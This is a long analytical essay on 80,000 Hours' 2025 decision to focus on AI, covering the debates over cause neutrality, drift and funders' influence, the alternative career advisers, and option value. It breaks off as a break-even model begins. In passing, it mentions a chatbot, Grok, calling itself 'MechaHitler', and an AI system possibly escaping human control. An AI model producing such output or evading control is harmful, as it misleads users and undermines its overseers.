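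The headhunting team gives employers lists of suitable candidates. 80,000 Hours stopped this service in 2021 because advising seemed more cost-effective, and restarted it in 2023, partly because shorter timelines made programmes with quick results more attractive. The team now searches for employers working on AI safety and governance, including related biosecurity roles. In April 2025 it introduced an automated system that cut the staff time for a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. It completed 100 searches that quarter, more than twice its previous record. By the end of the year it was putting more effort into searches that people run with AI tools, because it thought a few excellent searches for the most important employers were worth more than many good ones.

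### The case for a second brand

A commenter named Rocky was excited by the new direction but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it, leaving at least a small version of the general service under the 80,000 Hours name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust, search rankings and a recognised brand, and Rocky doubted that smaller projects could soon replace these.

Another commenter argued that the movement needs at least one career adviser that covers every cause, and that 80,000 Hours should remain one because it is the best candidate. Someone replied that the same reasoning applies to AI, since the movement also needs a strong AI career adviser and 80,000 Hours could become one faster than anyone else. The disagreement is therefore about which job is more urgent and which one another organisation could take over more easily.

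80,000 Hours said it had considered a second website and might still create one, but leaned towards changing the existing one. A new site would take time to build an audience, and the old one would continue to understate how urgent the organisation thought AI was.

The argument from lost time has since become less convincing for video. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel about AI under a new name, AI in Context. By September it had over 150,000 subscribers, more than three times as many as the organisation's main channel. The new channel had experienced staff and plenty of money, and its subscribers may not be looking for career advice, but it found an audience within weeks under a new brand while using the existing organisation's resources.

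Romain, who co-founded a French organisation that promotes effective giving, worried more about branding than about the allocation of staff. He had discovered EA while looking for advice on how to do good with his career, and was sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and the largest part of his 2024 donations went to AI. 80,000 Hours replied that it would keep its branding as a cause-neutral career adviser while making its focus on AI much clearer. Someone else warned that donors and founders might then assume 80,000 Hours was still covering careers in global health and see no need for a new adviser.

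### A narrower way into effective altruism

Romain's route was common. In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents named 80,000 Hours more often than any other factor as important for getting involved. A commenter who worked full-time on AI noted that about 30% of people in the movement say they would not have joined without its focus on their top cause.

An organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago said it had always encouraged students to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours at the end of the introductory course. The organisers were already uncomfortable with this because the advice leaned towards AI, and they would now probably stop recommending the calls. A former organiser there called the change a net loss for university groups, because the calls had been a strong incentive for new members and a useful exercise for those who had not yet chosen a cause.

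Jess Binksmith, the chief of staff at 80,000 Hours, suggested that groups offer students several advisers and explain what 80,000 Hours might be overlooking. She thought its career guide and planning template would remain useful whatever cause a student chose. Chana Messinger, the new head of video and a former CEA employee, accepted that fewer people would enter EA but thought the change was worth it. Other staff hoped to attract people the old message had missed, such as older professionals who respond to urgency.

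Bowerman said the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. NickLaing, who had also commented on Zabel's memo, correctly replied that it brought in many people anyway. Bowerman's answer explains why 80,000 Hours did not feel obliged to preserve the general route into EA, but CEA and the student groups were left to make up the loss. Robinson's chief of staff at CEA partly accepted that role and saw the decision as an application of EA principles, even though CEA might disagree about some details.

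The new policy at least reduced the honesty problem that had worried Zabel and most of the 2023 working group. One commenter thought it far better for an adviser with strong views to state them than to give "the mere appearance of openness". Students could now decide whether they wanted advice from an organisation that put AI first.

Some critics thought 80,000 Hours was not alarmed enough about AI. Geoffrey Miller argued that nobody had a credible plan for making AGI go well, and that encouraging idealistic people to join AI companies had helped those companies look safe. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for a complete halt. Staff replied that work on how to pause AI development was within their new focus. But they thought AGI was more likely to go well than Miller did, and that trying to persuade everyone to stop was less likely to work.

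### No warning, and no fixed way back

According to Messinger, 80,000 Hours had been discussing the change for more than a year. Most people who relied on the organisation learned of the decision only once it was final. A student organiser complained that nobody had consulted the community, and that even a warning would have given other career advisers time to prepare. Another member replied that 80,000 Hours was independent, had presumably consulted experts, and should do what it thought best.

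That reply is a good argument against giving the community a vote, but it does not address the request for notice. A few months' warning would have done little harm and would have let student groups arrange other advisers before their next course. NickLaing added that the announcement barely mentioned the largest downsides, including the hurt to people working on other causes. The head of the web programme, who had reviewed the text, agreed that it should have acknowledged them more.

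The most practical proposal came from a commenter who wanted 80,000 Hours to say in advance what evidence would make it return to its original focus. For example, it could promise to return if annual investment in AI fell below a certain sum, or if AI models had still not passed a certain test by 2030. This would reassure people in other causes that an emergency measure would not become permanent.

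80,000 Hours had already said it would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, but would need fairly strong evidence to change course. It did not announce a threshold for that evidence, though it planned to review its goals after 2025. In its May 2026 strategy, it said it was cause-neutral and would change its activities if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but again gave no measurement or date that would prompt a change.

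In January 2026, 80,000 Hours moved its AGI forecast later and kept its strategy. That is sensible if a decade still counts as urgent, but without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell how much later the forecast would have to move before the organisation reconsidered.

A good threshold would be hard to write. Investment can fall for financial reasons while research continues, and an AI model can pass a test without being able to do the work the test represents. A rule about timelines would also leave out the organisation's other two reasons. If governments settled the rules for AI, or if 80,000 Hours placed few people in the field, the strategy could fail even with AGI close. A promise to publish a full review on a fixed date, with results for career changes as well as forecasts, would cover more of these cases and be easier to keep.

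### Many more viewers, but how many new careers?

80,000 Hours was growing well before the announcement.

| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Costs, $ million | 6.66 | 9.09 | 10.38 |
| Hours people spent on its content | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job board vacancies | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 |

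80,000 Hours' costs rose by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while the time people spent on its content rose by 30%. It spent $4.8 million on advertising over the two and a half years to mid-2025. Its newsletter had more than tripled its subscribers since 2020, to over 560,000, but when 80,000 Hours analysed the results of its advertising in the spring of 2025, it found that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

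80,000 Hours' audience grew much faster after the change. The first long video on AI in Context was a 34-minute dramatisation of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. It had nearly two million views in its first week and 5.1 million by September 2025. In May 2026, Arden Koehler put the figure at over ten million. A second video, about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", passed three million views. By September 2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' content that year as in the whole of 2024, mostly because of video.

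80,000 Hours has not published an estimate of how many viewers changed careers, and in September 2025 it had not yet chosen how to measure the video programme. Even a very low conversion rate could matter. The AI 2027 video alone would have led to 100 career changes at a rate of one per 100,000 views, or ten at one per million, though some of those people would have changed careers anyway.

Headhunting placements can be counted more directly. By September 2025 the team had run 491 searches since the restart and knew of 24 placements in which it had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. 80,000 Hours said that in 15 cases from that year, the role would probably have stayed empty otherwise. Its evidence was that the employer had not been considering the person and the person had not applied by another route. This shows that the search found the candidate, but without it the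 employer might still have hired someone else.

In August 2026, Lucia De Santis reported that the service had helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025. It had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. Its main limitation was that roughly half of the people employers eventually hired had never been in its database of over 16,000 candidates.

The job board had produced more known placements than headhunting, including 142 in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that a survey of 91 organisations found about 181 more placements. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates, though it was also sending more weak ones. These placements covered several causes and included fellowships and volunteer roles, so they do not show whether the new focus put more people into AI safety.

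The organisation reached 50 staff in early 2026, including 15 in operations, 12 in career services and 11 in the podcast and video teams. It planned to keep growing, and said it had probably been a mistake not to grow sooner. In its May 2026 strategy, it defined its subject more broadly than "AGI" suggests, covering AI systems that seek power, extreme concentrations of power, and biological threats that AI makes worse.

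80,000 Hours kept its best-known general product, its career guide, after the change. In 2025 it decided to go ahead with a new edition because the text was nearly ready and would reach people who might later consider AI. It scheduled the book, published by Penguin Random House, for late May 2026. The new edition is still about finding a fulfilling career that does good, with two new chapters on AI.

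By the end of 2026, 80,000 Hours was also asking for help from people who would never change jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argued that the public could have more influence over AI than the AI companies, because politicians fear that voters will blame them for a disaster. An organisation with millions of viewers can achieve more with that message than with career advice alone, but its success will be even harder to measure.

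### Who advises on everything else

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours pointed people interested in other causes to Probably Good, which gives career advice across causes, and to Animal Advocacy Careers. It also suggested that someone might start an organisation for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security.

Probably Good has grown the most. *We grew ~10x last year* (Probably Good, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave it a grant to expand in late 2024, but does not give the amount. 80,000 Hours was already discussing its change by then but had not announced it. Nothing published shows that the funder intended the grant to fill the gap the change would leave.

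Probably Good closed its old advising service and built a new one, open to people at any stage of their career. *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (Probably Good, 2025) announced that the new service had roughly doubled its capacity by November 2025. Over about 18 months, Probably Good helped more than 85 people into careers it considered impactful, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period, which implies about five in that period. It judges its influence partly by asking people how likely they would have been to make the change without its help, and describes this method as a work in progress.

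| | 80,000 Hours, 2024 | Probably Good, to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advising calls | 1,317 in the year | over 500 in about 18 months |
| Clicks on job board vacancies | 961,519 in the year | over 150,000 a year |
| Newsletter subscribers | 562,535 | over 13,000 |

On these figures, Probably Good held about a quarter as many calls a year as 80,000 Hours had. The true share was probably higher by 2026, since the new service started partway through the period. Probably Good's job board had about a sixth of the clicks, and its newsletter was tiny by comparison. It has therefore replaced a useful part of 80,000 Hours' general advice but little of its reach.

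Open Philanthropy had also given Animal Advocacy Careers $1.5 million from its farm animal welfare budget before the change, after earlier grants of $500,000 and $432,000. According to Longterm Wiki's *Animal Advocacy Careers*, the three-year grant dates from February 2025. It provides $500,000 a year, more than twice the organisation's average annual spending in its first five years, when it filled 105 roles for a total of $950,000. *Animal Advocacy Careers 2024 Review* (2025) reports that the organisation helped 26 people into jobs at animal charities in 2024 and listed over 1,000 opportunities. Its services were small but established, and it did not need 80,000 Hours' general brand to reach people who already cared about animals.

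Biosecurity began to attract more support in late 2025. Probably Good (2024) had offered advice on biosecurity careers in *Interested in Biosecurity?* before 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus. Grace Braithwaite wrote on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum that she became the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub's first full-time employee in November 2025, with backing from Coefficient Giving. In March 2026 Abbey, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, wrote that biosecurity was probably neglected relative to AI safety at the margin. She wanted more people preparing defences against pathogens that AI might help someone design. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* listed new fellowships on AI and biology, including one from Kairos. In August 2026 Successif, which advises experienced professionals, was looking for a specialist biosecurity adviser.

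Much of this growth depends on the connection with AI, so it falls partly within 80,000 Hours' new focus. Nuclear risk does not seem to have gained its own specialist career adviser, although Barnes kept nuclear security among the subjects the job board would cover.

The other advisers have done least to replace 80,000 Hours' research and podcast. A student can now book a call about global health with Probably Good, but the adviser will have fewer new 80,000 Hours articles comparing careers outside AI to draw on. A researcher with a new argument about insects is also much less likely to be interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the best known in the movement.

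## 2025: is a focus on AI still cause-neutral?

Readers of the 80,000 Hours announcement disagreed about whether an adviser that works almost entirely on AI can still be cause-neutral. One defender argued that 80,000 Hours had always left out some causes, such as opera, beach cleaning and college scholarships, because it thought others did more good, and that it was now leaving out more for the same reason. 80,000 Hours had justified its focus in a similar way, saying that most of the very best careers now involved the transition to AGI.

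This defence relies on Schubert's strict definition of cause neutrality, which lets a person who has compared the causes fairly settle on one. Critics can accept that definition and still object that a comparison that was fair in 2025 may go out of date, so the person who made it must be able to choose again. 80,000 Hours had said it would do almost no research on careers outside AI, so its staff would be less likely to notice if another problem came to look more important.

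William MacAskill compared cause neutrality to the policy of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs whichever companies it expects to make the most money. He thought about 90% of its recent companies worked on AI, though the only primary source he could find put the share at over half. Y Combinator can be neutral with a portfolio like that because founders from every industry keep applying, and it would notice if the best applications began to come from outside AI. An organisation that stops looking at other causes needs another way to learn about better opportunities in them, such as hearing about them from someone else.

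The obvious substitute is research that compares causes, but specialists can rely on it only if someone keeps doing it, and the movement was doing little. David Moss of Rethink Priorities wrote in October 2025 that most remaining research compared options within a cause, such as different ways of slaughtering animals. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford had closed, although a newer group called Forethought had started work. One commenter wondered whether Rethink Priorities' own models had been the last properly funded comparison, and took them to show that putting everything into AI requires strong assumptions, for instance that existential risk is very high now and will later become very low. Another commenter thought there was at least a 25% chance that the risk would later become very low, because a civilisation spread over many star systems would be hard to destroy.

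### When a means replaces its end

The best-known criticism of the trend was *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (2025), an essay posted under the name Mjreard. Mjreard described a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. He worried that people who adopt AI safety as a means of doing good may come to treat it as the goal. He did not think everyone who dropped the label was making a mistake, since a movement's name can get in the way of useful alliances.

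Mjreard considered the defence that the change was at least more honest, since community builders had always, to some degree, measured their success mainly by career changes into AI and were now being clearer about what they hoped for. He thought this left open whether they had wanted people to work on AI safety or to do the most good. If they had wanted people to do the most good, the open discussion was valuable in itself. A student with great talent and enthusiasm for helping animals might do more good in that field, and another might find a mistake in the case for AI.

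Mjreard also argued that "AI safety" covers work of very unequal value. Someone who joins the field might try to prevent human extinction or to stop people using AI for petty scams. He thought the second kind of work barely counts for people whose aim is a good long-term future. But he noticed that successful organisations were reluctant to talk about extinction in case it put off talented recruits.

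His main example was BlueDot Impact's course. Its most accessible reading on the risks of AI discussed discrimination, copyright, the treatment of workers, privacy, loneliness and accidents with self-driving cars before it reached the risks he considered serious. More than once, he had met graduates of the course who did not seem to know that anyone worried about existential risk. He supposed that the organisers expected such people to understand the concern once they had jobs in the field. Organisations similarly planned to win respect with moderate work and use their influence later for something important. He compared this to a young idealist who enters politics, makes one compromise after another and forgets what the compromises were for.

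A commenter described three ways such a plan could fail. First, an organisation might never decide that it has enough influence, and keep gathering more until the chance to use it has passed. Second, its values might change in small steps, as in Scott Alexander's story of a Gandhi who takes pills that each make him a little more willing to murder, and so a little more willing to take the next one. An organisation that hires people for their connections outside EA might find its culture shifting, which drives out the staff who care most about existential risk and so shifts it further. Third, the staff might follow status. Effective altruists gain status among themselves by being frugal and principled and by reducing existential risk, whereas the wider world rewards large, prestigious projects. The commenter guessed that status was the most common cause. Mjreard thought all three were at work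 and made one another worse.

As a safeguard, he wanted people in AI safety to occasionally confront factory farming and explain why their own work mattered more. He thought that comparing a speculative project with suffering that is certainly happening would expose weak arguments. A reader objected that he treated veganism as a sign of moral seriousness, and called it one of the least cost-effective ways to help. The exercise does not depend on anyone's diet, however, and a specialist who does it honestly is comparing causes again, which the critics say specialists have stopped doing.

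### A stand-in for the good

Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, replied to Mjreard that she shared several of his worries and would love to see more research comparing causes. But she thought he had misunderstood her organisation. She argued that nobody can aim at "the good" directly, so every organisation picks an intermediate goal. For 80,000 Hours, that goal used to be career changes in several causes, and now it was helping people make AGI go well. In her view, only the intermediate goal had changed, not the organisation's relationship to the good.

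She supported this with examples from inside 80,000 Hours. Under her team's strategy, a reader would ideally learn how much AI might change the world, pick up EA habits of thought such as scope sensitivity, and move towards a better job. She expected to lose some readers by trying to do all three. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, had recently spent several weeks studying which problems within AI most needed people, including misaligned AI, AI-assisted coups, and the welfare of digital minds. She agreed that the analysis was not finished.

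Career changes were also a stand-in, as Koehler rightly says, and 80,000 Hours always had to judge which of them were improvements. But the old stand-in was not tied to one cause. Someone who moved into animal welfare could count as a success, and excellent results there would have been a reason to do more of it. Under the new stand-in, good results in AI show only that 80,000 Hours is doing its chosen job well. Bowerman's review could lead people to switch problems within AI, but it could not show that they would do more good outside it.

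Koehler (September 2025) argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that even organisations focused on AI should keep teaching EA ideas. She was speaking for herself, though her view shaped the website's strategy. She argued that researchers still knew little about which work would help, so people in the field would have to think for themselves and change direction often. AI would also raise moral questions that common sense does not settle, such as what rights AI systems should have, while money, hype and politics pulled people towards the wrong answers. She thought EA prepared people for both problems better than the alternatives did. The existing AI safety community, in her view, preferred professional, concrete work to re-examining first principles.

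Her argument is a good answer to the fear that recruits will never encounter the underlying ethics, provided that AI organisations act on it. It is a narrower defence of EA than the critics wanted. She mentioned that people trained in EA might leave AI if a more pressing problem came up, but treated that benefit as outside the scope of her memo.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, did not believe the community was as flexible as Koehler described. She called EA's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic" and said that support for the company was never up for negotiation. Ben West replied that, in his experience, effective altruists were more common in unglamorous projects. He estimated that they made up under 25% of the trust and safety teams at AI companies and over 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. Elmore answered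 that jobs at the companies still attracted the most talented people. Both were relying on impressions. A count of where graduates of EA and AI safety courses work would help settle the disagreement.

### How much drift has anyone measured?

Much of the evidence for drift is weak. Mjreard opened his essay by describing a retreat where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan and a talk on giving to charity was poorly received, but he labelled the story as fictionalised. The BlueDot reading list is better evidence, since anyone could check it, but it was a single example from one provider. By October 2025 BlueDot also had a course on AGI strategy that covered coups carried out with AI. MacAskill was pleased with this, though he thought the course could go further.

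In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026), who ran CEA's grants for local groups from 2018 to 2021, described how drift can happen. CEA decided whether to renew a group's grant mainly by looking at members who had gone on to promising jobs. Organisers often gave members career advice, so they had a reason to recommend jobs that CEA would consider promising, whether or not those jobs suited the member. hbesceli now considers this approach a mistake, but could not say how much it had affected the advice.

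The groups under that scheme were general EA groups, so a principles-first organisation can lose its openness too. A course can present every cause and still push students towards one of them if its funder rewards only certain answers. Drift is therefore a weaker argument for general programmes than it seems, unless their funders also change what they reward.

hbesceli also cited a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology. That says little, because anyone could vote. James Herbert replied with the 2024 EA Survey, in which members' overall satisfaction was stable and people who had joined at different times were about equally likely to expect to stay. Longer-standing members were less satisfied, as hbesceli had suggested. But a satisfied member may have stopped comparing causes, and a dissatisfied one may still do so every year, so the survey does not measure drift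 either.

A course provider could measure drift fairly cheaply by asking its graduates, a year or two later, which risks they work on, why those risks matter and what would make them switch, and then asking graduates of general courses the same questions. Nobody in these exchanges cited a survey like that. The evidence so far shows that incentives for drift exist, but not how many people have drifted.

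### MacAskill's third way

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (October 2025) wanted EA to help make the transition to a society with AGI go well, as a major focus but far from the only one. He rejected two views that he kept meeting. Some people in AI safety thought EA had done its job and could fade away, while others wanted it to go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

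He preferred to see AI as a set of predictions about the world that bear on almost everything people care about, and thought it was a mistake to treat it as a cause at all. Someone working on global development, for example, could ask how the poorest countries might share in the gains from AI. Most of his new causes were problems that neither AI safety nor biosecurity usually covers, including the welfare and character of AI systems, AI that manipulates people's beliefs, the concentration of power in a few hands, and the governance of space. He focused on them because they were neglected. Technical safety researchers had fellowships, and some could start on around $1 million a year including shares, but almost nobody was training people for these other problems.

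He gave rough figures for how far the movement should go. The table's four classic causes are global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biological risk.

| Part of the movement | MacAskill's suggested share |
|---|---|
| Course content on causes beyond the classic four | 30% or more |
| Online debate about the transition to a post-AGI society | about 50% |
| People working mainly on causes beyond the classic ones | about 15%, rising to 30% or more |
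| People who might move to those causes within a few years | 50% or more |

MacAskill strongly supported Robinson's principles-first approach for CEA, but worried that people could use the phrase as cover for promoting the causes they already favoured. Principles that never lead anyone to a new priority have little effect on which causes people support. One commenter asked for a prominent example, which would have made the charge easier to judge. The worry also applies to specialists, since an AI safety group can cling to its favourite research just as a general group can cling to malaria nets.

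He also claimed that effective altruists tend to achieve much more in AI safety than other people. He could not publish most of his examples, so he quoted Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, who had listed leading figures with EA-like values, including Neel Nanda, Ajeya Cotra and Buck Shlegeris. Parikh acknowledged that he knew a lot of effective altruists, that some people on his list would reject the label, and that EA might no longer attract such people. A commenter named titotal objected that the people who shape AGI most are those who build it at the leading companies, and that it would be wrong to say almost all of them hold EA values. Parikh's list is fair evidence that early EA attracted some excellent researchers. But he counted ambition and a willingness to take strange ideas seriously as EA values, and a good researcher in a new field is likely to have both anyway.

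MacAskill thought the switch from EA to AI safety student groups had probably gone too far. A typical member is about 20 and needs perhaps three years to become useful, which is late if AGI is close, but the newer causes would still matter after that. He accepted that AI safety groups were benefiting from a boom that an EA group might miss, and preferred universities to have both.

Claire Zabel, whose 2022 memo had argued for less emphasis on EA in recruiting, replied that she too now thought "the pendulum has swung too far". Her agreement is significant because her team had funded much of the shift. She added that most of EA's leading thinkers still held its values but no longer saw the movement as the best way to act on them.

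### Replies to MacAskill

NickLaing, who had pressed 80,000 Hours about its effect on EA, thought MacAskill had judged the movement too much by its ideas. He pointed to progress against factory farming and to $310 million that GiveWell had raised from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He argued that ideas come in waves and that people who have spent years building skills in one cause should not rush to the next. MacAskill replied that EA asks whether people are doing the most good, not just a lot of it. He expected the next two decades to bring more change than the last two centuries, in which case it would be surprising if the old priorities stayed right throughout.

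A commenter called cb doubted that the new causes could use many people yet. Newcomers would have few mentors and little feedback, so they could easily achieve nothing or push the field in a bad direction. The rare people with the judgement to do this work well would also be valuable in ordinary AI safety. And cb suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. MacAskill had partly anticipated the first objection, since he expected most people to follow other careers for now and switch later.

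The philosopher Toby Ord used a calculation to answer another objection, that nothing else matters if AI is likely to take over. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over, and a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value even if it does not. The chance of a very good future is then 10% × 10%, or 1%. Solving either problem completely would raise it to 10%, but halving both would raise it to 55% × 55%, or about 30%. MacAskill calculated that with a 90% chance of takeover and only a 50% loss from everything else, preventing takeover entirely would do better, giving 50% of the possible value against 41% for halving both. But halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one, so a high risk of takeover does not by itself justify ignoring the rest.

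Wei Dai thought some of the new problems could not be solved without pausing AI development for decades. For instance, deciding whether AI systems deserve moral concern may depend on understanding consciousness. If members of the movement had built careers on solving such problems quickly, the movement might become overconfident and make it harder to agree on a pause. MacAskill favoured slowing down but expected the early months to bring the largest gains. He thought going from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as going from one decade to two.

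Dai answered that several problems might all have to be solved together. In his illustration, the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If four such problems must all be solved, the chances are about 6%, 32% and 59%, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first. The disagreement affects what recruiters should do, because a movement that believes Dai would train more people to campaign for a pause.

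Jakob Lohmar's reply to MacAskill was the most relevant to neutrality. He argued that comparing causes has become more valuable if the number of promising ones has grown from about five to as many as 20, but that MacAskill put more emphasis on moving people into the new causes than on finding out which are best. Adopting MacAskill's whole list would not necessarily make a movement better at revising it.

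### People who came for other causes

For people who work on global health or animals, the dispute is partly about whether they still belong. A commenter on Neel Nanda's Quick takes, who had joined when the movement was a few hundred people concerned with global poverty, wrote that AGI had "completely taken over EA".

The complaint predated the 80,000 Hours decision. In the discussion *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a commenter reported that global health workers at EA Global were sometimes unsure whether they still belonged there. Another had asked the organisers of a conference in Boston whether it was worth attending. The organisers expected about 10% of participants to focus on global health and development and planned to give the subject about 15% of the content. That was enough for this person, who would have doubted whether to go if there had been half as many such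 participants.

Global health workers can easily leave EA because they have many other conferences and employers. Their field would also carry on without EA. By one commenter's rough estimate, EA spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on health aid. Losing these workers would hurt EA more than global health, since the people most likely to leave are those best able to argue that some other cause deserves more. If they go, the remaining members will agree more about AI without having learned anything new about it.

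Some people defend the focus on AI by saying that aligned AI will end malaria and factory farming anyway. Even if it did so in five years, the people and animals helped in the meantime would still matter. The same reasoning would imply that AI will solve the problems of AI, so it cannot show that AI safety deserves priority.

Animal advocates can also contribute to decisions about AI. In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller pointed out that people usually talk about aligning AI with human interests and forget some 70,000 other species of vertebrates. Zach Groff, commenting on MacAskill's essay as zdgroff, thought wild animals and invertebrates deserved their own places on any longer list of causes. He would be concerned if more than 50 or 60% of the movement's discussion were about AI, because a wide range of causes shows newcomers that people can share the principles and disagree about the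 conclusions.

### Did the money decide?

A more cynical explanation is that EA organisations followed their funders. A commenter named Ozzie replied to Mjreard that the movement had only a few large funders, who cared more about specific work on AI safety than about ethics or good reasoning in general. Ozzie pointed to the name of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team and to 80,000 Hours' reliance on Open Philanthropy's money, and was not surprised that 80,000 Hours did what its funder would like.

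Mjreard thought that leaders had more freedom than this implied, because there were perhaps 200 people whom Open Philanthropy would be enthusiastic to see lead such work, and they could safely be 20 or 30% more open about their motives. Ozzie answered that most charity leaders fear having to lay off staff, and that money also has less visible effects: people come to believe what is convenient, boards choose leaders who suit the funder, and those who disagree get frustrated and leave. In the older discussion, someone described the same pressure on job seekers, who may switch to AI because that is where the jobs are.

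The events of March 2025 do not fit the simplest version of the charge. CEA and 80,000 Hours both depended on Open Philanthropy, but CEA refused to become an AI organisation in the same month that 80,000 Hours nearly became one. 80,000 Hours had also ranked AI first since 2016. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy told MacAskill's readers that his team was open to funding more of the new causes than it received applications for, and that "AI safety is not the end of cause prio".

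Ozzie's subtler version is harder to dismiss because it does not assume that anyone was insincere. Open Philanthropy's staff and most of the leaders they funded found the arguments for putting AI first convincing. But a donor of the same size who put animals first would have funded different organisations, whose leaders would have been just as sincere. Open Philanthropy's money gave its conclusion far more weight than the arguments could have won for it in open debate.

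This also weakens the defence that specialists can leave comparing causes to others, since those others need money too, and much of it would come from the same source. Ozzie wanted ordinary members to pay for the movement's shared work themselves, and thought they had so far failed to do so.

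## 2025: how much option value is lost by specialising

Someone can compare the causes fairly, choose AI and still be wrong. The mistake does less harm if they can easily change course. 80,000 Hours called its new strategy a bet, and a commenter on Zabel's memo had already warned against committing the movement to one pitch while its priorities might still change. A bet like this gives up option value, the value of keeping other choices open, which economists learned to calculate in the 1970s.

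### Why waiting can be worth something

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied decisions that permanently change the natural environment. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners could put off the road and still build it later, but once they built it, they could not get the old forest back.

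Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument as a choice over two periods. In the first period, a planner decides whether to develop a piece of land. If she develops it, it stays developed. If she preserves it, she can decide again in the second period, when she knows how much people value the land in each state. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land, and E for the average over everything that might happen. Her two choices are worth

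Preserve: V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

Develop: V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]

A planner who forgets that she will learn something compares only the averages, and so values preservation at B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}. Her mistake is the option value:

Option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

Option value is never negative. Suppose a road will be worth 6 in the second period and a forest will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. The forest is worth 5 on average, so a planner who compares only averages prefers the road and sees no reason to wait. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average. The option value is the difference between 8 and 6, so she should build now only if having the road early is worth more than 2.

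Henry proved that planners who rely on averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Option value therefore matters even to effective altruists, who usually hold that altruists should not be averse to risk.

The option value argument applies only when a decision is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain, and the decision maker will learn something useful by waiting. The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, adds that both sides of a decision can be irreversible. This matters for AI because a movement that waits will also lose an option if governments settle the rules for AI in the next few years or if an AI system escapes human control.

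### What would be hard to rebuild

Stefan Schubert helped apply this reasoning to effective altruism in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017). The article measures how reversible a decision is by the direct cost of reversing it. Its examples are growing large, taking a political side and relaxing standards of honesty, which are all easier to do than to reverse. According to the article, it is "not implausible" that most of the movement's expected value comes from its freedom to take up new causes.

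Parts of a general recruiting programme would be easy to restore. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online, and an organiser can update a reading list in a few weeks. People who know how to run a conference can run one on any subject, and funders could move money back even more easily.

Trust and reputation take longer to build. AI in Context found an audience within weeks, but people may watch a video from a channel they have just discovered without trusting it to guide their career.

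Student groups are fragile because their organisers graduate. If nobody takes over for a year or two, the next organiser starts with no members and no one to ask for advice. *Why EA community building* argues that EA and AI safety groups both need excellent organisers, and that if all the best ones chose one kind, the other might disappear. CEA's pilot groups grew quickly with extra help from CEA, but those groups still had organisers.

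People who are good at comparing causes may be the hardest thing to replace. They need years of practice, and few employers want them, especially since Oxford's Global Priorities Institute closed. If the movement stopped comparing causes, it would lose the skill it needs to recognise that it should resume. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that members' support for research on prioritising causes fell to its lowest level in the 2024 EA Survey.

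The movement's early growth gives some idea of what rebuilding would require. According to *Building an Effective Altruism Community*, between 25 and 100 people worked on community building full-time in 2016, with a combined budget of about $8 million, most of it belonging to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. The main annual meeting had grown from about 75 people in 2013 to 1,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to BlueDot was over three times that 2016 budget, so money would not be the main obstacle. Rebuilding would take several years and a few unusually good organisers. They could draw on thousands of existing members, but they would have to work under a name that FTX had damaged.

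In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill cites LessWrong as an encouraging example because it declined and then recovered after a relaunch. He thinks online communities can settle into either a lively or a quiet state, because people want to write where others are already writing. That would make a revival possible but hard to start. One successful relaunch is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail.

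### A break-even model

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two recruiting programmes that cost the same. All the numbers in this model are invented. Let *p* be the probability that another cause turns out to be the top priority. The specialised programme yields 10 units of good if AI remains the top priority and 2 if it doesn't, since a few of its recruits will retrain. The general programme yields 7 either way, because its recruits go where they are most needed.

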